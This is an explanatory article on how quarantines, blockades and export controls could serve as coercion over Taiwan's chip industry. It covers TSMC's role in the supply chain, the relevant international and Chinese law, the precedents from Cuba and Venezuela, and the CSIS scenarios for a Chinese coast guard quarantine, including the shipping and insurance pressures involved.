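# Quarantines and chip-export restrictions as coercion short of invasion in US-China chip competition

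## Taiwan's chips and the dispute over the island

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including most of the processors that train and run large AI models. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory. The United States, whose companies buy the bulk of those chips, sells Taiwan weapons but does not promise to fight for it.

Public worry about Taiwan's chips mostly concerns an invasion, meaning a landing of Chinese troops on the main island, but governments can also use chips as leverage in smaller ways. China could impose a quarantine, using coast guard ships to inspect or turn back traffic to Taiwan, or it could withhold minerals that chipmakers need. The United States already uses export controls, rules that make a sale abroad depend on a government license, to limit which chips and chipmaking machines China can buy. All of these measures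 affect a manufacturing process that crosses several borders.

### From design to server

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market in AI processors, design chips that can hold more than a hundred billion transistors. Nvidia owns no factory that could make them. Its engineers use specialized design software, mostly from American firms, and license ready-made blocks of circuitry instead of designing everything from scratch. Both the software and the blocks have to fit a particular manufacturer's process. TSMC, or Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, works with 13 suppliers of design software and 37 suppliers of licensed blocks, and by 2025 its library held about 93,000 blocks. A customer that moves a finished design to another manufacturer therefore has to redo much of the work.

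TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. It pioneered this business in 1987 with a promise never to sell chips under its own name, so that customers could share their designs without helping a competitor. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

The design reaches the factory, or fab, as a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A machine uses light to print the pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Other machines etch the pattern in, add material and polish the surface, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, stresses this dependence in an analysis from about 2022.

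Chipmakers give each generation of their manufacturing processes a name such as 7-nanometer, 5-nanometer or 3-nanometer. The names no longer match any physical dimension, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. Blackwell, the processor family that Nvidia launched in 2024, is made on a process from TSMC's 5-nanometer generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other foundry has competitive volume at the equivalent level. Samsung comes closest, but for much of 2025 only 30% to 40% of the chips on its 3-nanometer wafers worked. Samsung could not supply its own flagship phone and bought processors made at TSMC instead.

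Money alone does not close such a gap quickly. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to full production.

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, because the processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Manufacturers build this memory by stacking memory chips on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS, machines place the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of very dense wiring and then mount the assembly on a base. Since 2024 TSMC has produced packages three and a half times as large as the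 biggest area that a chip-printing machine can print in one exposure, and a version five and a half times as large was due to finish qualification in 2026.

In the last, less specialized step, contract manufacturers mount the packages on circuit boards, add ordinary processors, network links, power and cooling, and bolt everything into racks for a data center. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta also do much of this work, partly in plants in Mexico and the United States.

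Taiwan's strength is therefore in the middle of the supply chain, in making wafers and advanced packaging. The designs are largely American, the memory is largely Korean, and the machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Taiwan's plants cannot operate without a steady flow of goods from abroad, which matters for any plan to pressure the island from outside or to seize it.

### How much depends on TSMC

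TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most sophisticated chips in Taiwan, according to The Economist's *Any Chinese curbs on Taiwan’s trade would carry big economic costs* (2025). *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts the company's share above 90%.

The 90% figure is several years old. Defense Priorities took its version, 92%, from an April 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, which counted 2019 factory capacity for processes below 10 nanometers. Since then, Samsung and Intel have added advanced capacity, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has started making 7-nanometer chips, and TSMC itself has been producing 4-nanometer chips in Arizona since late 2024. The share also depends a lot on which chips count as "most advanced". It is safer to read 90% as "nearly all" than as a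 current measurement.

Sales figures are more reliable, although they also cover older chips. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of worldwide foundry sales in 2025 at 69.9%, up from 64.4% a year earlier (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). TSMC's sales came to $122.5 billion, compared with $12.6 billion for Samsung in second place. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives the island over 78% of the market when Taiwan's other foundries are included, though Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in a large number. TSMC prefers a smaller figure, claiming 40% of a more broadly defined market that includes packaging, testing and companies like Intel that make their own chips.

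AI has steadily pushed TSMC's business toward its newest processes. In the second quarter of 2026, chips made on 7-nanometer and newer processes brought in 77% of its wafer revenue. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors as well as PC and server chips, made up 66% of total revenue, up from 58% in 2025. Nvidia has reportedly passed Apple as the largest customer, with 19% of 2025 revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

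The Economist attributed 77% of TSMC's sales to North American firms and 7% to Chinese ones. TSMC's own figures for 2025 are 75% and 9%, with another 9% going to the rest of Asia outside Japan, 4% to Japan, and 3% to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sales have shifted toward North American customers since 2024, when the split was 70% North American and 11% Chinese.

These percentages classify sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so an iPhone processor counts as a North American sale even when a factory in Zhengzhou assembles the phone. Chinese industry therefore handles many more TSMC chips than the 9% figure suggests, and a stoppage would idle Chinese assembly lines as well as American data centers. Still, the customers with the most to lose are American. Some Taiwanese take comfort in this and speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for these chips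 protects the island from attack. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan will not end soon, because TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there in addition to its investment in Arizona.

### What each government says about Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. The Republic of China, then the government of all China, took over the island at the end of the Second World War. It retreated there in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists. It has governed Taiwan ever since, and has been a democracy since the 1990s. The People's Republic of China, founded in Beijing in 1949, has never governed Taiwan.

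Beijing holds that Taiwan is a province of China and that its status is an internal matter. It prefers what it calls peaceful reunification, but its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. Beijing alone judges whether the last condition holds, so in practice it can invoke the law whenever it likes.

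Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, maintains that the Republic of China and the People's Republic of China are not subordinate to each other. On this view, Taiwan is already a sovereign state under its existing name and does not need to declare independence. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, is more open to the idea of one China that each side may interpret in its own way. Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

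In 1979 the United States recognized the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. It "acknowledged" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China, a verb American diplomats chose because it stops short of agreement. It also gave notice that it would end its defense treaty with Taipei. Congress responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintaining its own capacity to resist force "or other forms of coercion" against the island.

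The Taiwan Relations Act also addresses measures short of invasion. It declares that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes", would be of grave concern to the United States. The Act leaves the response to the president and Congress and does not oblige them to take military action. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials explained that policy had not changed. President Trump, asked in February 2025 whether he would let China take the island by force, declined to comment. This policy of deliberately leaving the question open is usually called strategic ambiguity. It leaves both Beijing and Taipei unsure how the United States would respond, especially to a quarantine in which no one had fired a shot.

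### Coercion and taking by force

Most later writing on this subject relies on a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *Arms and Influence* (1966) between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Taking it requires only enough strength to overcome the defender, whose opinion does not matter. To coerce someone, an attacker threatens or inflicts harm, always keeping more in reserve, so that the victim decides that giving in is better than enduring the harm.

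Unlike an invasion, which would try to seize Taiwan, a coast guard quarantine would by itself leave the government in Taipei in place. It would succeed only if that government or its supporters abroad made concessions.

The difference between coercing Taiwan and invading it is especially large for the chip industry. Defense Priorities argues that captured fabs would be "a hollow prize". Fighting could wreck them, many of the engineers might leave, and even an intact plant would stop once the United States and its allies cut off machines, parts and materials. This argument weakens somewhat as China's own toolmakers improve, but it still looks strong for extreme ultraviolet machines. If the argument holds, a government that wants chips would gain far more from a Taiwan that cooperates under pressure than from one it has conquered. But Beijing's claim is to the territory and predates the industry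 by decades. Defense Priorities also expects that Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it saw unification slipping away.

Schelling also separated deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand for years without being carried out, but compellence usually requires inflicting harm until the other side acts, so the coercer needs a clear demand and a way to stop.

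Coercion often fails because the target doubts that complying will end the pressure. Every threat implies a promise to stop if the target complies, and a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to do so. If China demanded that ships bound for Taiwan first clear Chinese customs, and Taipei agreed, Chinese officials would have the shipping records and a precedent, which would make the next demand easier to enforce. Since Beijing says openly that its final aim is unification, Taipei has good reason to doubt that the pressure would stop at paperwork. Many Taiwanese also remember that Beijing promised Hong Kong autonomy, then curtailed it after 2019. Beijing could make its promise easier to believe by asking for very little, but it would then gain very little.

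American export controls face the same difficulty. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington intends to hold back their chip industry whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions, and the controls cannot change Chinese policy. The controls may still succeed as denial, which is judged by whether they keep chips out of China rather than by whether Beijing changes its behavior.

### Pressure in two directions

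China can disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan by interfering with the ships and aircraft that serve the island. It can also refuse to export materials that chipmakers elsewhere depend on, such as gallium and rare earths. The United States and its partners, including Taiwan, restrict the chips, machines and software that reach China.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state can exploit a bottleneck in the world economy only if it has legal authority over the companies at that bottleneck and institutions able to use that authority. Washington has such authority over Nvidia, the Dutch government over ASML, and Beijing over Chinese mines and refineries. Beijing also claims authority over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan but cannot exercise it, so it cannot order the company to withhold a shipment. It would have to use ships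 to assert control from outside.

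## What separates a quarantine from a blockade, an embargo and an invasion

Several of the measures Beijing could use to assert control from outside look much the same to the captain of a cargo ship, because a coast guard cutter and a destroyer can both order the ship to turn around. The measures differ in who gives the order, where, under what law, which cargo the enforcers want to stop, and what they do if the captain refuses.

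| Measure | Who carries it out | Where | Claimed legal authority | What it stops | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Coast guard and other law-enforcement agencies, with the navy in support | Waters around Taiwan, perhaps its airspace | China's domestic law | Ships or cargoes that do not meet Chinese rules | Threatened, with limited force against ships that refuse |
| Blockade | The military | Approaches to ports, coasts and airports | The law of naval warfare, or none stated | All ships and aircraft, whatever their flag | Used against anyone who tries to get through |
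| Embargo | Trade and customs officials | The state's own borders and companies | Its own trade law | Its own trade with the target | None |
| Export control | Licensing officials | The same, plus some foreign firms that use its technology | Its own export law | Named goods without a license | None |
| Invasion | The military | Taiwan's main island | The Anti-Secession Law and a claim to be settling an internal matter | Trade stops as a side effect | Used from the start |

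A Chinese seizure of only Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island group a few kilometers from the mainland, would be an armed attack but not an invasion in this sense. A blockade could also be the first stage of an invasion, and for the first few days people outside Beijing might not know whether it was.

A government that imposes an embargo withholds its own trade, which it is generally free to do. Such pressure can be effective without ships. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil. At least one tanker changed course, and Mexico stopped its shipments. Because American forces had boarded no ship under the Cuba oil rules, Just Security's April 2026 analysis, *The United States-Cuba Oil Embargo and International Law*, classes the campaign as an embargo and not a blockade. Strictly, the tariff threat went further than an embargo, since it reached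 other countries' trade. On the prevailing view, economic pressure alone is not "force" under the United Nations Charter, though the same analysis argues that depriving a country of fuel breaks a separate rule against coercive intervention.

### Two definitions of quarantine

In *Implications of a Coercive Quarantine of Taiwan*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, Martin, Gunness and colleagues (2022) define a blockade, in its legal sense, as a wartime operation against an enemy nation. Beijing would reject the word because it does not accept that Taiwan is a nation. They use "quarantine" for an operation before any armed conflict in which China decides which ships, aircraft, cargo and people reach the island, in order to show who is in charge. They do not mean the term as a judgment on legality.

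The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a simpler test in its June 2024 paper *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, based on who leads the operation. It is a quarantine if law-enforcement agencies lead with military support, and a blockade if the military leads with coast guard support.

In practice the two definitions mostly describe the same operation. Both have the coast guard in front and the navy nearby, and in both China lets necessities through because it cares more about making Taiwan comply than about starving it. Both teams looked for published Chinese doctrine on quarantines and found none, whereas Chinese military writers do describe a joint blockade campaign with missile strikes and mines. So "quarantine" is a category foreign analysts have inferred from China's behavior. CSIS expects Beijing to avoid the word and announce something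 like "enhanced customs inspection rules".

The RAND and CSIS definitions differ over aircraft. In RAND's version, Chinese air force planes intercept flights to Taiwan and perhaps divert them to mainland airports. Under the CSIS test, an operation that relied on fighter jets for half its work would be hard to call law enforcement. The CSIS test is also easier to apply as events unfold, because anyone can see which ships are boarding others, while RAND's "before armed conflict" criterion depends on how others react.

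### When a blockade counts as aggression

The UN General Assembly's 1974 *Definition of aggression* counts it as aggression when one state's armed forces blockade another state's ports or coasts, whether or not anyone has declared war. The UN Charter mentions blockade only as something the Security Council may order, though people often assume that it lists blockade as an act of war. *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats this mistake.

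Beijing could dispute two terms in that definition, arguing that Taiwan is not a state and that a coast guard is not an armed force. The first argument is weaker because the drafters noted that they used "State" without prejudice to questions of recognition. Still, many governments have one-China policies that would make it awkward for them to insist that the definition covers Taiwan.

Declaring a blockade may also have different consequences from enforcing it. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, said in Bloomberg's *Tanker Blockade Spurs New Legal Questions on Venezuela Campaign* (2025) that lawyers broadly agree that declaring a peacetime blockade of another state is aggression. But he said open conflict starts when warships begin to stop and seize ships.

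Beijing has its own reasons to avoid a formal blockade. In the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Armed Conflict, the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), Rob McLaughlin, an Australian professor of military law, explains that the law of blockade governs wars between states. A government that declares a blockade against rebels tacitly recognizes them as a party to a war, which is how Britain interpreted the Union's blockade of the Confederacy in the 1860s. Other countries could then declare themselves neutral and claim neutral rights. This would embarrass Beijing. INDSR, Taiwan's defense research institute, says a lawful blockade must also be effective and cover the ships of all countries, including the blockader's own. China could hardly meet that standard while letting through ships that had filed the right forms.

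### What a coast guard may do

McLaughlin says Beijing could instead describe the operation as policing around a rebel province, as Sri Lanka did during its war with the Tamil Tigers. But such policing is lawful only in the territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. A coastal state may also enforce customs and immigration rules out to 24 miles. Beyond that, out to 200 miles, it has rights over fish and seabed resources but not over passing merchant ships.

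On the high seas, government ships may board a foreign vessel without its flag state's permission only on narrow grounds. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem*, written about American operations against Iran in 2026, lists piracy, slave trading, unauthorized broadcasting, lack of nationality, and the vessel really having the same nationality as the ship that stops it. These grounds do not include breaking another country's domestic rules.

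Even if every government agreed that Taiwan was a Chinese province, China could police ships close to shore and check customs papers a little farther out, but it would have no right to stop a Danish container ship 60 miles from Kaohsiung. China could stop such ships anyway and accept other states' condemnation, as France did when it stopped foreign ships on the high seas during the Algerian War without ever making its legal basis clear.

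Chinese domestic law has a much wider reach. The Coast Guard Law of 2021 covers "maritime areas under Chinese jurisdiction" but doesn't define the phrase, as CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* (2024) points out. The law lets the coast guard use weapons against foreigners who infringe Chinese sovereignty, expel foreign warships and temporarily close areas of sea. Rules adopted in May 2024 added a power to detain foreign ships that enter Chinese waters illegally. Beijing could also invoke the revised Maritime Traffic Safety Law, according to the Lowy article.

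Chinese officials already apply this language to the waters east of Taiwan. When patrols began there in June 2026, China's transport ministry said it was "fully exercising" the country's law-enforcement jurisdiction at sea (China Daily, 2026). Taiwan's coast guard replied that month that Beijing has no sovereign rights there and is violating international law (Focus Taiwan, *CGA condemns China's maritime operations in waters east of Taiwan*, 2026). In September, a Chinese coast guard spokesman called the area "waters under China's jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island*, 2026).

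Chinese planners have worked on the legal case for a blockade too. In 2020, two researchers at the military's National Defense University published a chapter on how China might justify one while limiting the foreign response. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Uses Legal Warfare to Support Maritime Blockade Against Taiwan* notes that several of the domestic laws came after the chapter.

### Cuba, 1962

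This use of "quarantine" comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers debated air strikes and an invasion, but he chose a middle course. On October 22 he announced a "quarantine", under which the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. A blockade would have implied a state of war, and the softer word also helped him win the support of the Organization of American States. "We called it a quarantine because blockade is a word of war," his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 2002. Holland (2025), in *White House Orders U.S. Military to Enforce Venezuela Oil ‘Quarantine’*, recalled the remark when the Trump administration revived the term.

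Soviet ships with military cargo turned back. Moscow then withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba is a rather poor model for Taiwan. Navy destroyers enforced it, so by the CSIS test it was a selective blockade, and Cuba's statehood, unlike Taiwan's, was undisputed. Martin and colleagues nevertheless think Beijing could copy it, because Kennedy showed resolve while leaving the Soviets ways to back down.

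The American revival of the word "quarantine" may be more useful to Beijing than the original use, because Washington will now find it harder to object to the label. In December 2025 Trump ordered a "blockade" of sanctioned tankers serving Venezuela, and within days a White House official was calling it a quarantine. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the same word in January (Judson, 2026, *Rubio Says Oil 'Quarantine' Gives US Leverage Over Venezuela*).

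### Quiggin's objection

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026), in *China's last best hope for conquering Taiwan has already failed*, thinks a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan is a bluff. He was answering the Lowy article, which warned that China could strangle Taiwan with customs paperwork. He argues that a quarantine has no legal basis, and that Kennedy's euphemism worked only because the Soviets did not want a war either and let it stand. If ships ignore the Chinese coast guard, he says, China must give way or use armed force, and a vessel that commits acts of war is a warship whatever uniform its crew wears. He adds that China already tried this in June 2026, when its coast guard demanded papers from ships east of Taiwan. Taipei told shippers to ignore the demands, and trade carried on.

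He is mostly right about the law. The RAND researchers claim no legal status for the term, and McLaughlin's analysis supports the same conclusion for anything beyond the territorial sea. McLaughlin also warns that a quarantine that looked and worked like a blockade could, as a matter of law, start the armed conflict Beijing was trying to avoid.

But the argument from RAND and CSIS holds even if China's legal claim is invalid, as long as the claim is useful to people who would rather not fight. If China presents the operation as domestic law enforcement and lets food through, Taiwan or the United States has to decide whether to be the first to use military force.

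Those who have to comply are also mostly shipping companies with businesses to protect. A line that calls at Shanghai every week has little reason to risk a fine, or its access to Chinese ports, by refusing to file a form. In 2013 China declared an air defense identization zone over much of the East China Sea and demanded that aircraft report to it. CSIS notes that many airlines complied, including American ones.

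Quiggin also leaves out the options between letting a ship pass and going to war. A coast guard can block a ship's path, put inspectors aboard or penalize the owner later. In 1995 Canadian patrol ships fired warning shots and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. Spain called this illegal and took Canada to the International Court of Justice, but neither country treated it as a war. Similar actions around Taiwan would be far more dangerous.

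His evidence from June is weaker than he suggests. *Quasi-Quarantine Operations Held East of Taiwan* (Lin, 2026) reports that the Chinese ships radioed merchant and fishing vessels for port and navigation details and did not use force to deny access. The patrols therefore tested whether crews would answer the radio but left open whether they would resist a boarding party. The patrols also did not end, and by September the Institute for the Study of War judged the presence very likely permanent in *The PRC Normalizes "Law Enforcement" East of Taiwan* (2026).

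Quiggin's argument depends on what happens when a ship first refuses to be boarded, and no ship has done so yet. *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback* (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026) reports that Taipei told Taiwanese ships off the east coast to ignore inspection demands and promised that its coast guard would step in if necessary.

### Hard cases

Suppose Beijing announces that every ship bound for Taiwan must first file a customs declaration with Chinese officials, but sends no ships to enforce the rule. CSIS expects such an announcement to scare off some business by itself. Without an operation at sea, this is closer to what Washington did to Cuba's oil supply, a domestic rule that works through fear of penalties elsewhere. It becomes a quarantine when cutters start checking which ships have filed. This complicates forecasts of a quarantine, because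 the rule might win China most of the compliance it wants without meeting the definition.

A quarantine depends much more on a standing rule that other ships must obey than on the number of boardings. The milder of the CSIS scenarios has only one or two boardings in a week. The boarding of one Taiwanese freighter would cause enormous alarm, but on its own it would be an incident. Chinese officers boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near Kinmen in early 2024 to check its papers, and that did not amount to a quarantine.

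If the freighter flew Taiwan's flag, Beijing could claim that it was a Chinese ship, which Chinese officers may board anywhere. That argument fails for a Taiwanese-owned ship registered in Panama or Liberia, because jurisdiction depends on a ship's flag, not its owner.

After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, the Chinese military closed six areas around Taiwan for live-fire drills from August 4 to 7, 2022, and warned ships and aircraft to stay out. Some of the areas reached into waters that Taiwan claims as its own. Taiwan's defense ministry likened the closures to a blockade, and McLaughlin's Lieber Institute article calls them essentially a rehearsal for one. But Taiwan's ports stayed open, and ships sailed around the closed areas. The closures were not a quarantine either, because Beijing did not claim to regulate Taiwan's trade. Governments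 routinely post warnings around naval drills, but the location of these drills was unusual. If China had joined the areas together and kept them closed for weeks, the closures would have been hard to distinguish from a blockade.

An inspection rule covering only chips would still be a quarantine, since China could choose which cargoes to target. To buyers it might look like an export control, but a real one would require power over Taiwan's fabs that Beijing lacks. Most chips leave the island by air, and a coast guard cannot stop cargo planes, so enforcement would fall to the air force and the operation would start to look military. The law of war would be little help, because its contraband rules cover goods bound for an enemy. A navy that wants to stop neutral ships from carrying an enemy's exports needs a full blockade.

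Both RAND and CSIS expect a coast guard cordon with warships behind it, so this is the standard case more than a borderline one. Since 2018, the China Coast Guard has been under the People's Armed Police, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. The 2021 coast guard law allows it to carry out military operations and does not restrict them to wartime. Many of its ships came from the navy, and some carry 76-millimeter guns. The CSIS paper on the coast guard recommends that Washington designate the force as an arm of the Chinese military.

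The chain of command does not by itself determine whether an operation is military or police work, however. The US Coast Guard is by statute a branch of the armed forces, but its boardings of drug smugglers' boats are still police work. China's maritime militia, whose crews work from fishing boats, has a weaker claim to civilian status. An article from SPIL Mumbai, an Indian international law society, describes it as part of China's armed forces and commanded by local military officers.

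Without warships behind it, a Chinese quarantine would probably hold against Taiwan's coast guard, which has 10 oceangoing ships against more than 150 on the Chinese side, by CSIS's count. It would probably not hold against Taiwan's navy or an American escort. The officers who board a freighter may be doing police work under Chinese law, but the threat that keeps other navies away is military, so "non-military" describes only the boarding. If Chinese warships began stopping merchant ships themselves or laying mines, the enforcement would be military too. Martin and colleagues warn that any form of quarantine would probably escalate quickly to the use of force.

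## How China could quarantine Taiwan

The most detailed public account of how China might quarantine Taiwan comes from CSIS, which published two scenarios in 2024 after holding tabletop exercises and surveying experts. One scenario targets a few ports and the other covers the whole island. The ship numbers are educated guesses because no Chinese plan is public, but the scenarios are specific enough to compare with what Chinese ships have done since.

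### The limited quarantine

Beijing would first spend days or weeks preparing the coast guard and the Maritime Safety Administration, a civilian agency that manages shipping traffic. During that time, it would also mobilize part of the military and call up fishing boats from the maritime militia. To outsiders, this would probably look like the run-up to another exercise.

Officials then announce "enhanced customs inspection rules". Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must file a declaration with Chinese authorities before it arrives. Chinese officers may board ships that fail to comply, inspect them on the spot and question the crew. The owners also risk fines and restricted access to the Chinese market. The rules take effect 48 hours later, which gives Beijing time to position its ships. The delay also gives companies with ships already at sea time to file, which makes the demand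 look more like ordinary regulation.

The officials' target is Kaohsiung, in the southwest, though they name no location. About 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade came in through Kaohsiung in 2022. It is the island's busiest port for containers and oil, and Taiwan's largest liquefied natural gas terminal is nearby. More than ten Chinese patrol ships take up positions off Kaohsiung, and a smaller group waits off Taichung and Taipei. The ships sail inside Taiwan's 24-nautical-mile customs line and sometimes approach its territorial sea.

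About 20 militia boats spread out along the 24-mile line. Their crews have no authority to board ships, but they keep watch and make it harder for Taiwan's coast guard to tell what is going on. China could send far more boats, but CSIS suspects Beijing would worry about the crews' discipline in a confrontation.

The navy stays farther out, with nearly 30 warships, including submarines, in five groups around the island. They leave merchant ships alone. They track American and Japanese movements, discourage other navies from interfering, and respond if Taiwan's navy tries to escort ships into port. CSIS expects Washington to hesitate before sending warships against Chinese coast guard cutters, and the US Coast Guard has too few ships in the region to confront them instead. Only 13% of the American experts in the CSIS survey, and 9% of the Taiwanese ones, were "completely confident" that the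 United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine, though others may still have thought intervention likely.

In the first week, Chinese officers stop and search just one or two ships, and only Taiwanese-owned ones. All Chinese-flagged ships file their declarations and sail into port, and most foreign lines do the same. Several companies from Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere publicly refuse to file. If the resistance goes no further, Beijing starts to withdraw after about a week, but leaves more ships around Taiwan than before.

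In CSIS's judgment, which is not based on a calculation, compliance by around 75% of shipping companies would be a considerable success for China. That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because Chinese-flagged ships make up a significant share of the traffic and the others only have to fill in a form. But if the remaining quarter included Taiwan's own large container lines and the tankers that bring its gas, much of the trade Beijing most wants to regulate would continue without its permission.

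### The full quarantine

The larger scenario starts with the same kind of announcement and the same 48 hours' notice, but Beijing draws a zone around the entire island.

| | Limited quarantine | Full quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Unannounced, mainly Kaohsiung | Announced, all waters within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan |
| Coast guard and maritime safety ships | More than 10 off Kaohsiung, fewer off Taichung and Taipei | More than 36, off ports on every coast |
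| Militia boats | About 20 | About 40 |
| Navy | Five groups of warships | Five groups and the aircraft carrier *Shandong* |
| Searches | One or two in a week | At least one or two a day |
| Seizures | None | Several ships, held in Chinese ports |
| Main phase | About a week | More than two weeks |

In the full version, companies need Chinese approval before their ships may enter, while in the limited version they only have to declare their cargo. Chinese officers also inspect some ships from the dozen or so countries that recognize Taipei, as well as Taiwanese ships.

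Chinese crews making one or two searches a day for two weeks would board 14 to 28 ships, a small share of the traffic to Taiwan, whose ports receive dozens of ships every day. CSIS still expects a noticeable drop in trade, because many companies would delay their shipments until they knew how strictly China meant to enforce the rules. These delays would therefore account for most of the lost trade.

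### Two unequal coast guards

By CSIS's 2024 count, the China Coast Guard has at least 150 oceangoing ships and more than 400 smaller ones, making it the largest coast guard in the world. The Maritime Safety Administration adds at least three dozen oceangoing ships. Estimates put the militia at more than 100 large boats and up to 3,000 small ones, though most of them work in the South China Sea. Taiwan's coast guard has 10 oceangoing ships and about 160 smaller vessels, and it also has to look after more than 300 harbors.

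CSIS's full scenario uses 37 ships, which it describes as about a quarter of China's oceangoing law-enforcement fleet, though the share is closer to a fifth by its own ship counts. To keep ships on station continuously, navies commonly plan on owning three for each one at sea, because the others are in repair, in training or in transit. By that rule, China would need about 110 ships to keep 37 on station, well over half the fleet. China also uses its coast guard to patrol around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and Scarborough Shoal, which China took from the Philippines in 2012.

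The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, and Taiwan's busiest ports face it, so Chinese ships could go home for fuel and fresh crews and return quickly. A quarantine of a few weeks therefore looks well within China's means, but one lasting a year would force Beijing to neglect its other disputes at sea. CSIS adds that even the shorter operation would be far more complex than anything China has tried.

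Taiwan would run short of ships much sooner. Its coast guard has been sending vessels to shadow the Chinese patrols of 2026, which is feasible when there are two Chinese ships. Three dozen would outnumber its oceangoing ships by almost four to one. Small boats can help near the harbors but are poorly suited to getting between a large cutter and a freighter.

### Why a few boardings might be enough

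China would not need to stop most ships if their owners complied with the quarantine. CSIS thinks threats of fines and lost market access might be enough to persuade most of them.

Container lines are the easiest shipping companies for China to threaten. Six of the world's ten busiest container ports are in mainland China, and a ship that unloads at Kaohsiung may be due at one of them the same week. Chinese officials have undisputed authority to inspect and hold ships there. China used its ports as leverage in October 2025, when it began charging special fees to ships with American links in response to similar American fees on Chinese ships. Both governments suspended the fees a month later.

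If all the big foreign shipping lines refused to file, Beijing could not shut them out without hurting its own factories, because foreign lines carry a large part of China's exports. But the lines compete, and each would prefer that another refused first. Tanker operators whose ships rarely call at Chinese ports have less to lose by refusing. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) expects shipping companies to obey whoever seems to control the water they are crossing, or to avoid the area.

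Insurance adds to the pressure. Shipowners buy cover against war and seizure separately from cover against ordinary accidents. Insurers can usually cancel war cover on seven days' notice, sometimes three, and then offer new cover for each voyage at a higher price. Banks and charterers insist on this cover, so a ship without it generally stays away from the area.

Calling the quarantine a customs measure might also affect insurance. The standard London wording for war policies excludes ships that a government detains for breaking customs or trading regulations. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court applied that exclusion to the *B Atlantic*, a cargo ship that Venezuela had held since 2007 after smugglers strapped cocaine to its hull. The owners lost even though they had known nothing about the drugs. If Chinese officers impounded a ship under "enhanced customs inspection rules", its insurer could try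 the same argument. A court might well rule that Chinese customs rules do not apply off Kaohsiung, but the *B Atlantic*'s owners waited 11 years for a ruling, and filing China's customs forms would cost a shipowner less than a dispute like that.

### The Persian Gulf in 2026

Shipping in the Persian Gulf collapsed in 2026, which could be read as evidence that insurers can close a sea route almost by themselves. Well over a hundred ships a day normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the only way in or out of the Gulf by sea. Within days of war breaking out between the United States and Iran, traffic fell to a small fraction of that. The collapse is certain, but the lowest counts probably miss some ships, because some crews switched off the broadcast signals that trackers rely on.

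Insurance probably explains less of the fall in traffic than the attacks do. Ships were under fire, and by July a vessel of the French line CMA CGM was a candidate for scrapping after a missile hit it in the strait. Several insurers canceled their war cover in the first days, but owners could buy it back at a much higher price, and Washington also offered government-backed cover. Most ships still stayed away. If a lack of insurance had been the main obstacle, those offers should have brought many of them back. Higher premiums must have kept some ships out, but insurers were reacting to the missiles, so nobody can cleanly separate the two causes.

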